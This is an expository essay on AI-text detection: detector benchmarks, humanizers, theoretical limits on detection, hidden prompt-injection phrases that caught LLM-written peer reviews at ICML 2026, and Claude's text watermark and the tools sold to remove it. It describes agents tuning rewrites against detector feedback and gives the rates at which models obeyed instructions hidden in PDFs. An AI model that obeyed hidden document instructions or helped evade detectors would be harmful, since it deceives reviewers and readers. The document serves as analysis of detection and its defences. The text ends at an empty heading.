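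The last column uses what Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. Thresholds aren't comparable between companies, because a score of 0.8 may mean different things from different detectors. Under a policy cap, an institution decides what share of human writing it is prepared to flag, sets each detector's threshold to stay within that share, and compares how much AI text each one misses. GPTZero failed completely under the 0.5% cap because its scores bunch at the extremes. It flagged the same 0.71% of human passages (about 14) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed at most 3% of AI passages.

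Short texts were harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and it missed 22% of the news snippets written by one model, although that figure seems to be based on only nine. GPTZero missed 44% of the same snippets. Originality.ai returned no score for some short passages.

### Light edits and a different humanizer

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They took 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each: the abstract polished on its own, the abstract polished with the full article as context, and a new abstract written from the article. The researchers tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on every text,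 then again after a humanizer, Undetectable AI, had rewritten it.

Their results on the simplest cases are close to those of Jabarian and Imas. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, and Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch, though GPTZero missed about 15%. The disagreement comes from the other cases they tested.

One difference is that Karr and colleagues tested lightly edited text, while Jabarian and Imas's corpus contained only wholly human or wholly machine-written text. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from the earlier period and 80% from the later one, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues see this as punishing people for help that many universities allow. The edits may have been heavier than "light" suggests, because the researchers asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound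 more human, not just to correct grammar.

The humanizers also differed. After Undetectable AI rewrote the abstracts, both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI versions. GPTZero had also done badly against StealthGPT, so it was mainly Pangram's result that changed. The genre may have contributed, as scientific prose is hard for detectors even without a humanizer. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts were still accurate, and an abstract that misreports its paper is of limited use to someone trying to cheat.

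### Tests from the second half of 2026

Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai that were available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages by 99 established writers, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. When a language model wrote from a basic prompt, each detector missed 1% or less of the texts. When the model was given five passages by an author to imitate, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%. They did worst on scientific writing, where Pangram and GPTZero missed about a quarter of the imitations. The test did not use a humanizer or give the model any feedback.

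Pangram 4 followed later in the year. *IdeaLens* (2026) compared clean AI text with humanized or otherwise disguised versions across seven evaluations and found that Pangram 4's detection rate was an average of 4.9 percentage points lower on the disguised versions. The drop was larger on one humanizer benchmark, where the rate fell from 98.1% to 78.5%. A smaller detector, EditLens-3B, dropped from 89.8% to zero on the same benchmark.

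*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1 detected 97% of the wholly AI-written documents and flagged none of the 9,687 human-written English texts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, also detected 97% and flagged only one human text. One of the study's twelve authors works for Pangram.

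Humanizers vary in effectiveness at least as much as detectors do. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard that runs 11 commercial humanizers on 33 texts and scores the output with seven commercial detectors. A score of 1 means the detectors rated the text as certainly written by a person. The best humanizer averaged 0.96 and the worst 0.13.

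Wang and colleagues also wrote a program to check whether numbers, names and quoted phrases were unchanged after rewriting. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Without quoted phrases, many of which were only sample wording, the range was 11–58%. These figures rest on about 20 documents per tool, and only AI systems checked the program's work. But the samples that Jabarian and Imas print make the figures easy to believe. In one, StealthGPT rewrote a story about a state senate vote and added a "recent court loss" that was not in the original.

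In the model by Hu and colleagues, the evader's losses from distorting the text protect the defender. A false number could expose an evader in a chemistry paper but may do him no harm in a marketing email. However, Wang and colleagues found no reliable tendency for the most evasive tools to distort text more, so a careful evader may be able to find one that evades detection with little distortion.

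Disguising text from one detector can make it more visible to another. Wang and colleagues ran an open humanizer on AI-polished government prose. This made the text harder to recognise as AI for Jev, a general decision model they used as a detector, but easier for two detectors based on word predictability. Similarly, in the two-feature game, an evader who disguised feature A left feature B visible. Jev was still the most accurate detector after humanizing, but at its default threshold it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

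### How well could any detector do?

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) sets an upper limit on how well any possible detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. For any set of texts a detector might flag, there is a gap between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest such gap across all possible sets. It is 0 if people and models write every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

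The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate minus its false positive rate cannot exceed TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts.

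Sadasivan and colleagues express the result as a limit on AUROC, another name for the AUC of the CAPTCHA experiments, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one. It is also the area under the curve that shows the detection rate for each false positive rate *x*. The curve can't rise above *x* + TV or above 1, and the area under those two limits gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

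If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.595. If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.875. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the best detector's error rate as (1 − TV)/2 when half of all texts come from each source, which is 45% at a TV of 0.1.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a defender may have more than one passage to examine. They apply the same formula to *n* passages from a single source, replacing TV with TVₙ, the distance between collections of *n* passages. Unless TV is exactly zero, TVₙ approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows.

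A detector can be more accurate when it has more passages by the same writer. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI passages and 45% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1. A detector that checks one passage for the phrase is right 55% of the time. If it goes with the majority across 101 independent passages by the same writer, it is right 84% of the time, and with 501 passages about 99%. For any kind of difference, the standard inequality TVₙ ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(*n*/2) gives a lower bound on the distance between sets of *n* independent passages. With a TV of 0.1 and 459 passages, TVₙ is at least 0.90, so the ceiling on AUROC is at least 0.995 and the best detector's accuracy is at least 0.95.

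Both results are correct, but they apply to different evaders. The ceiling holds even for a defender who moves last and knows exactly how people and models write. It seriously limits the defender only if the evader can reduce TV, for example by training a model to write like a particular group of people, while keeping the text useful for his purpose. The reply requires many reasonably independent passages from one source, which describes an account that posts hundreds of product reviews better than a student who hands in one essay. An evader who writes some passages himself breaks the assumption of a single source. A longer essay may help the defender, but *Who Wrote This?* points out that errors aren't mathematically guaranteed to fall towards zero as a text gets longer.

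*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, calls the theoretical ceiling on detection pessimistic because it ignores the length and number of texts. Recent measurements also suggest that the ceiling matters less than it first seemed. The ceiling rises with the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, and no detector can beat it, so a good detector proves that TV is large. A detection rate of 97% with almost no false positives means that TV was about 0.97 or more on the documents that Desai and colleagues used.

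Even successful evasion has usually left the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text well above zero. When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased AI text several times over, the AUROC of an early detector, DetectGPT, fell from 0.965 to 0.252. The detector was now ranking most pairs of human and AI texts the wrong way round, so reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.748. That is possible only if TV was still at least 0.29. Ren and colleagues likewise found that rewritten AI text the old classifier no longer recognised still differed from human writing. A classifier trained on the right examples could separate the two almost perfectly, even for single sentences.

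### Who can test against whom

The advantage depends on which side has access to the other's latest work. Ren and colleagues describe a published classifier as the leader, or first mover, in a Stackelberg game. The classifier stays fixed between updates, and the evader can keep changing a text until it passes.

One study tested this with scientific abstracts. An AI agent used the detector's verdicts to improve its rewriting instructions. Pangram detected 96% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27% of the agent's. The researchers then ran three rounds against their own small classifier, retraining it before each new round on all the AI text from earlier rounds. The agent needed more attempts in later rounds but won each time, and in the last round the classifier caught only 49% of its sentences. An alternative detector caught 99%. It also learned from the unlabelled texts it was judging, so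 it had examples of the agent's latest method before making its decisions. Both detectors wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences, which is far too many for use on individual students.

Feedback of this kind is cheap. The Decoder reports that software access to Pangram 4 costs $0.05 per 100 words, so testing 20 drafts of a 500-word essay costs $5. A bad verdict on a private draft has no consequences for the evader. He is like the evader in the coin-toss game who could retry without penalty, except that he submits only after a draft passes. Keeping a classifier private would take away some of this feedback, but less than it once did, because general models now detect AI text about as well as Pangram and anyone can ask one to check a draft.

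Detector companies, too, can buy access to their opponents' products. Anything a humanizer returns is AI text by definition, so a subscription provides labelled training examples. Such examples are much harder to get when an evader uses private instructions, like those of Ren and colleagues' agent. The detector company may well receive the evader's texts, but they arrive unlabelled and mixed with everyone else's.

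The best-documented delay followed the release of a new language model, not a humanizer. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and Ren and colleagues found that Pangram recognised only 34% of the abstracts it wrote as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram's own tests at the time showed 99.5%, perhaps because they used longer or more typical texts. But when Pangram released its next version, it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) dates that release to 13 May, ten weeks after GPT-5.4 came out, and a bug fix to 18 May. Ren and colleagues then saw a large improvement.

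An evader who can already generate and test rewrites can respond to such an update within a day. Humanizer companies have to respond for all their customers' texts at once, and they don't always keep up. Undetectable AI, which beat both detectors in Karr and colleagues' study, was the humanizer that scored only 0.13 on the October leaderboard. The study used Pangram 3.2, which Pangram had since replaced more than once. The reversal could be due to retraining or to differences in the texts, settings and detectors.

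A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on how well the evader has prepared. In 2026, a journalist at Indicator, a publication about online deception, found a weakness in the detector Pangram and built a set of 588 AI texts to exploit it. Of these, 86% passed as human, though the journalist was still fairly impressed by how well Pangram had performed overall.

### False accusations

Defenders could catch more humanized text if they were willing to falsely accuse more people of using AI. Pangram has several internal models that detect humanized text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing as AI-generated. Its released detector therefore misses some humanized text that the company could catch.

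The Decoder reports that Pangram puts the false positive rate of Pangram 4 at 0.0041%, or one in about 24,000 documents. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 human-written essays would falsely accuse about four students, compared with 710 at the 0.71% rate that Jabarian and Imas measured for GPTZero. Independent tests roughly support Pangram's figure. *IdeaLens* found no false positives in 10,000 web pages from 2019, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found two in 20,100 pages from a period it treats as free of AI text.

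Nearly all of this evidence comes from old writing, because only old writing is certain to be human. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023–2025, from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology, but nobody can say how many of those scholars had used AI. Human writing also changes over time. Ren and colleagues trained a small classifier on human abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones from before ChatGPT. Its false positive rate on single sentences rose from 14% for 2010 to 27% for 2020. Commercial classifiers are much better, but their makers also have little recent text that they know is human.

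Early AI detectors often mistook non-native English speakers' writing for AI text. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-proficiency essays by non-native speakers and found an average false positive rate of 61%. The detectors made few such errors on essays by American schoolchildren. Many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. It is unclear how biased today's classifiers are. Jabarian and Imas did not report separate results for non-native writers. Karr and colleagues warn that students who use AI to translate or polish their own work are at particular risk, but they did not test this group.

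For mixed text, the false positive rate depends on what the institution forbids. Some benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count a text as AI prose if a model changed about 2% of its words, whereas Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and both rarely labelled one "AI". Also counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raised its false positive rate about tenfold, and Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" labels included. A defender who wants to catch partial use of AI therefore has to accept far more false accusations than one who looks only for essays written entirely by AI.

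Even a very low error rate doesn't settle whether a particular text was written by AI. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing insisted that his story was entirely his own after Pangram flagged almost all of it. Pangram had also flagged a winning story in that year's Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to Desai and colleagues, an investigation cleared the author, and the story later took the top prize. Honest writers now test and revise their work against the detector much as evaders do. The Week quotes a journalist who runs his own drafts through Pangram before publication and rewrites sentences he wrote himself until they pass.

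Karr and colleagues recommend that universities look at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation before punishing anyone. Pangram already offers a tool that replays how a Google document was written and shows whether the writer pasted in large parts of it. An innocent student can use this to answer a false flag if they wrote in a program that keeps such a record.

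## Hidden phrases that exposed AI-written peer reviews

A student can run his drafts through an AI detector before handing them in, but organisers of scientific conferences have used a test that evaders can't try in advance. The organisers send each submitted paper to several expert reviewers, whose reports help decide whether to accept it. Some reviewers upload the paper to a language model and submit what it writes, even where the rules forbid this. The reviewer is then the evader, and gives the model a file that the organiser, as the defender, has prepared.

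*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect reviews written by language models. The organiser hides an instruction in the paper's PDF, for example in white letters on a white background, telling any language model that processes the text to include a particular phrase in its review. The organiser then searches each submitted review for that paper's phrase. Security researchers call hiding instructions this way indirect prompt injection and usually study it as an attack.

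### Why the phrase has to be random

Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of phrase. The most successful was an invented citation, such as "Kunz et al. (2018)". It combined one of 9,999 common American surnames with one of 11 years, which gives 109,989 possibilities. They also tried a set opening, such as "This paper explores the key aspect", with 1,200 possible wordings, and a technical term from a list of 1,000 rare ones. For all three kinds, the organiser picks a phrase at random for each paper.

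Drawing the hidden phrase at random protects honest reviewers because their style hardly affects whether they are flagged, whereas a trained classifier may repeatedly flag someone with an unusual style. If an honest review happens to contain *m* of the *N* phrases in the set, the chance that one of them was drawn for that paper is *m*/*N*. The expected number of false flags across all honest reviews is therefore *M*/*N*, where *M* is the total number of matches between those reviews and the set.

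Rao and colleagues counted such matches in 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, a machine-learning conference held before ChatGPT existed. The last column below is derived from their counts.

| Phrase | Size of set | Matches per human review | Expected false flags in 10,022 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| Set opening | 1,200 | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 4.564 | 46 |

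Technical terms do badly because reviewers use them all the time, and the set is too small to make up for it.

An organiser with thousands of reviews wants to limit the chance of accusing even one innocent reviewer, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. The standard method divides that limit equally among the reviews. With a 1% limit and 10,022 reviews, each review is allowed about a one in a million chance of a false flag. But even a review that contains just one citation from the set has a one in 109,989 chance of a false flag, which is above its limit, so the standard method could never flag anyone.

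Rao and colleagues rely on the fact that the chance of at least one false flag cannot exceed the expected number of false flags. The organiser counts the matches in all the reviews before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper. If *M*/*N* is below the limit, the organiser can safely flag every review that contains its own paper's phrase. Otherwise, the organiser first sets aside the reviews and phrases with the most matches, and so misses some AI-written reviews.

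The researchers tested this by adding 100 AI-written reviews, each containing its assigned phrase, to the ICLR 2021 reviews. With a limit of 1%, the test caught all 100 when the phrases were citations, 6 when they were openings and none when they were technical terms. It flagged no human-written reviews, and made no false flags among 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024.

### Detection rates by model

This kind of test can catch a review only if the model follows the hidden instruction. The table shows how often each model did so when the instruction was in white text. Each figure is based on 100 papers, or 30 for the web version of GPT-4o.

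| Model | Invented citation | Set opening | Technical term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web version | 100% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, through software | 98% | 80% | 82% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 89% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 83% | 85% |

Other ways of hiding the instruction were less reliable. When the researchers put it in a symbol font, o1-mini included the citation in every review, but Gemini included it in only 3%.

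Rao and colleagues also tested simple defences that a vaguely suspicious reviewer might try. The citation survived paraphrasing by another model in 94–100% of cases, while the set opening never did. When they asked GPT-4o whether a paper contained hidden text that would affect a review, it found the citation instruction 19% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how a reviewer who knows exactly how the test works would fare, and all of the models are now old.

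### The test at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the method in 2026, when it received 24,661 papers. It had two policies for reviewers. The conservative policy banned language models entirely. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers under the conservative policy had chosen it or said they would accept either one, according to the organisers' statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds that 486 reviewers recruited late had to follow the conservative policy.

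The organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000 and looked for reviews containing both. The second phrase makes a great difference to the error rate. Suppose that all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy were honest, and that each happened to contain ten phrases from the dictionary. With one phrase per paper, the expected number of false flags would be

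53,000 × 10/170,000 ≈ 3.

With two phrases per paper, it would be

53,000 × (10 × 9)/(170,000 × 169,999) ≈ 0.00016,

or about one chance in 6,000 of a single false flag at the whole conference. The organisers calculated the actual chance as 0.0001. A classifier with the false positive rate that Pangram reports for its version 4 would flag about two honest reviews out of 53,000, and one with a rate of 1% would flag 530.

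The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, or 1.5% of the reviews under the conservative policy. A person then checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it. The calculation above can't rule out that error, because it assumes that an honest reviewer has never seen the phrases.

Agarwal and colleagues report that ICML deleted all the flagged reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because the test had flagged more than half of them. The heaviest penalty was for reciprocal reviewers, who must review other people's papers in order to submit their own. The test had flagged 398 of these reviewers, and ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The first version of the statement wrongly described all 506 flagged reviewers as reciprocal, and the organisers corrected it on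 26 March.

Many more reviewers broke the rule than the test caught. After the conference, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey that excluded the reviewers already caught. Of the 732 respondents who had worked under the conservative policy, 22.5% admitted using a language model. The 506 flagged reviewers were between 4% and 5% of everyone under that policy, so if the survey answers are typical, the test caught about one rule-breaker in six. The share caught may be even lower, because Pangram classified only about half of a sample of reviews under that policy as human-written, although the rest would include some that a model had only edited.

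The test was unlikely to catch most of the other reviewers who used a model. A reviewer who asks a model to improve a few sentences doesn't need to upload the PDF, and one who uploads it to understand a proof may still write the review himself. The organisers said the test might catch only the "most egregious and careless uses", where someone uploads the paper and pastes the model's answer into the review form.

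### The order of moves

The organisers were the last to see the other side's choice and act on it, even though they hid the phrases before any reviewer opened a paper. A reviewer who didn't know about the test couldn't respond to it, and the organisers compared his review with the phrases only after he had submitted it.

Reviewers also lacked the advantages that evaders have against CAPTCHAs and classifiers. They had one attempt at each review, got no feedback from the detector until they were penalized, and often had their own papers at stake.

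These advantages depended on the evader not knowing about the test. Unlike the result of the coin toss in the two-feature game, the randomly drawn phrases are in a file on his computer. Random selection makes an honest reviewer very unlikely to write the phrases by accident, but a dishonest one can still look for them. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the design protects honest reviewers well but catches dishonest ones only if they are careless, because every paper the defender sends out contains the key.

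Rao and colleagues had published the method almost a year before ICML used it, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that its use at the conference was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, scheduled for 12 February to 12 March. One reviewer wrote on Reddit's r/MachineLearning that every paper in his batch contained an instruction to include two phrases, and correctly guessed that ICML was checking for compliance.

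The 795 flagged reviews are therefore a poor measure of what a truly secret test would catch. They are better evidence that a test can keep working after it becomes public, since many reviewers evidently hadn't heard about it or didn't check for it. Reviewers under the permissive policy, who risked no penalty from the test, triggered it about twice as often, in 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews. Greater care among reviewers under the conservative policy could explain some of that difference, but the permissive policy also allowed more use of language models, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

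### Using it again

A few months later NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the papers submitted to it. Reviewers could use chatbots for background research but could not upload the papers to them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers soon noticed the instructions and complained on social media. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own paper. The article gives no count of flagged reviews, so it doesn't show how much less the test caught the second time.

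If the test catches 80% of pasted reviews when nobody is prepared, and half of the reviewers who would paste one learn to evade it, the detection rate falls to roughly 40%. If nine in ten learn to evade it, the rate falls to roughly 8%. The false positive rate from chance matches stays the same, because it depends on the random choice of phrase and not on whether reviewers know about the test. Organisers can therefore keep using the test to catch careless reviewers. The human check becomes more important, though, because more honest reviewers will have seen the phrases and may repeat them in a complaint or as a joke.

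This protection survives repeated use only if the organisers keep drawing phrases at random. The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as one of the phrases in the NeurIPS prompts, and plenty of people could write that without AI. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases for every paper, the proof by Rao and colleagues would not apply. The NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the details, saying they couldn't do so "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention".

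The test can also weaken without reviewers doing anything. AI developers want their models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, because attackers hide instructions there too. Shortly before ICML's submission deadline, the organisers found that their instructions worked more than 80% of the time on most models. Rao and colleagues had found a higher rate, 95–100%, for citations in white text, but ICML asked for two phrases and tested newer models. Some respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues praised ICML's test but called it "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models could get around it.

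### Consent and covert instructions

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust that peer review depends on. The ICML organisers also appealed to trust, but thought reviewers threatened it by breaking their promise not to use language models. They punished only people who had made that promise, and stressed that they were not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and co-invented the method, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews.

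Reviewers had agreed to the rule but not to a secret test of whether they kept it. Still, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that violations could lead to rejected submissions. Authors had an interest too. ICML's *LLM Policy* aims, among other things, to respect authors who don't want their papers fed to language models, and authors had requested the conservative policy for 29.4% of main-track papers. The objection about consent seems fairly weak for reviewers who had made an explicit promise.

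Hidden instructions can harm people who have broken no rule. When ICML rejected a reciprocal reviewer's paper, any co-authors lost their submission too. The instructions can also make innocent authors look guilty. ICML forbids authors to put them in papers, because some have used them to get favourable reviews from language models, and it asks reviewers to report anything suspicious. The reviewer who posted on Reddit was about to report the first paper in his batch when he checked the others. Auer initially rejected a NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. He withdrew the flag after finding prompts in a second paper and reading about them online, but he suspects that other reviewers have rejected papers for the same reason. The NeurIPS organisers said they were asking every reviewer who reported a prompt not to penalise the paper, but that doesn't help authors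 whose reviewers mark the paper down without reporting the prompt.

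## Claude's text watermark and the tools sold to remove it

The ICML organisers had to send a file containing their secret phrases to the people they were testing. A text watermark avoids this weakness because the defender, the company that runs the model, keeps the secret key. The evader is a user who wants to pass off the model's text as their own. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would watermark the text its Claude models write, and within days developers were offering tools to remove the mark.

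### Choosing words with a key

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random number determines which one it picks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the watermark changes only the source of that random number. A formula combines a secret key with the last few words to produce numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can reproduce the numbers later and check whether the text fits them. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is the same for the players, but anyone who knows pi could recognise the sequence of moves afterwards.

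In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that at OpenAI in 2022 he worked out what he believes was the first scheme for watermarking a language model's text. It uses a method of random selection called the Gumbel-max rule. For each candidate word, the scheme produces a number *r* between 0 and 1. If the model gives the word probability *p*, the word's score is *r*^(1/*p*), and the model writes the word with the highest score.

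| Candidate | Probability *p* | Number from the key *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| wet | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The model writes "overcast". The numbers would be different after other words, and over many choices each candidate is chosen with probability exactly *p*, so a reader can't notice the watermark.

To test a text, the key holder works out *r* for each word in it and adds up the scores −ln(1 − *r*). "Overcast" scores 2.30. The test needs only the text and the key, not the user's prompt or the model's probabilities, which the key holder usually won't have.

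Words written by a person are unrelated to the key and score 1 each on average. In marked text, words with a high *r* are chosen more often, which raises the score. A word that had probability 1/*k* scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* on average, which is 1.5 for a choice between two equally likely words and 2.08 for a choice among four. A 200-word marked passage of only two-way choices would score about 300, and an unmarked one about 200. Unmarked scores have a standard deviation of about 14, so a threshold of 235 flags about 1% of unmarked passages and practically all the marked ones.

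### The tournament version

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. It replaces the Gumbel-max rule with a knockout tournament. The model draws candidate words at its usual odds, so a likely word may enter several times. The key and the preceding words determine a new 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. Candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. Winners advance to the next round, and the model writes the word that wins the final.

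Suppose the first round pairs "grey" with "overcast" and "grey" with "wet". "Grey" has a 0 in this round and the other two have a 1, so "overcast" and "wet" advance. In the second round "overcast" has a 0 and "wet" has a 1, so the model writes "wet". Google reported using 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion entries, so its software calculates each word's chance of winning instead of running the matches.

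The detector looks up the digits of each word in the text and averages them over all the rounds. Unmarked text averages 1/2. In marked text, the first-round average is 1/2 + *d*/4, where *d* is the probability that two draws produce different words. If the choice is between two equally likely words, *d* is 1/2 and the average is 0.625. Later rounds add less, because the remaining candidates are more alike.

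The tournament also leaves each word's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Anthropic cites a test Google ran on part of its Gemini traffic, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked answers.

### Text that carries little signal

Neither scheme can add a watermark signal when only one word is possible. Under the Gumbel-max rule, a word with probability 1 scores 1 on average, just as it would in human writing. In the tournament, every candidate is that same word, so the tournament can't favor a different one.

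Suppose the model chooses between two options for only one word in five of the 200-word passage and has no real choice about the others. The average score for marked passages drops from 300 to 220, below the threshold of 235, and the detector catches only about 15% of them. It catches about 78% of 1,000-word passages of the same kind, because the signal grows in proportion to length while the random variation in the score grows only with the square root of length.

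The watermark has little room where the wording is fixed. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Code often has to be exact too. If a user asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, the mark can appear only in the corrections. Aaronson is more optimistic about code, since programmers can choose variable names, spacing and the order of many operations, though how much of this freedom remains presumably depends on the task.

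OpenAI's figures show that its own watermark, textGrain, is harder to detect in shorter passages and in mathematics. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described detection in mathematics as "substantially lower". Pangram does far better on ordinary AI text, with far fewer false positives. The advantage of a watermark, like that of ICML's random phrases, is that an honest writer's style hardly affects the risk of a false flag.

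### From August to December 2026

Aaronson says OpenAI's leaders decided not to use his scheme, mostly because they feared customers would leave for a competitor that didn't watermark. The EU removed much of that worry by requiring every provider in its market to mark AI-generated content from 2 August 2026. Anthropic signed the accompanying Code of Practice in July.

When Southern's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (2026) covered Anthropic's plans on 11 August, the company had not yet published any way to detect the mark. Two days later, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) summarised an investigation by the news site Bleeping Computer, which had found new removal tools online, older services for evading AI detectors, and a GitHub project starred by more than 4,500 users. Many developers claimed that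 their tools worked, but nobody could verify this without a detector. The tools often only deleted hidden characters or file metadata. Deleting hidden characters does not affect Claude's text mark, which consists entirely of word choices.

Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, built the first version of the best-known remover in about five hours. According to SC Media, he admitted that it could not yet do the rewriting needed to remove the mark. *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 19 August the tool did rewrite text and had more than 14,000 stars, though it still did not guarantee that the mark was gone. Stanciuc dates the start of marking to 2 August, but on 14 August Anthropic still wrote that "future Claude models" would carry the mark. The first removers may therefore have appeared before there was much marked text to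 use them on.

Some of the demand came from people with nothing to hide. Some Claude subscribers cancelled over the watermark, and Aaronson's readers pointed him to a prominent blogger who was sure it made the writing worse. Aaronson replied that the model had always picked at random among many equally good versions, and that changing the source of randomness makes no difference a reader could detect. Meyer's better objection is that the mark treats authorship as all or nothing. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a novelist who has Claude translate her own book gets a fully marked text. Anthropic acknowledges that the test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A university that treated every detected mark as proof of cheating would therefore accuse some students who wrote their own essays, even if the detector never made a statistical error.

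Providers had until 2 December to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark may be unreliable on six of the older models under some settings.

The detector has remained much less available than the watermark. Aaronson understood in August that anyone would be able to use it, but on 20 November *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) noted that most people still could not. In December it was in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI, which began watermarking in October,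 also restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

Restricting access to the detector denies evaders feedback, but it also prevents most people who receive the text from checking it. Google also restricted the detector for its Gemini watermark, and Aaronson says this made the watermark of little use to fellow academics who wanted to know whether their students were cheating. He mostly sends them to Pangram instead. Cryptographers have proposed splitting the key so that the public could test for a mark without being able to create one.

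### What rewording does to the mark

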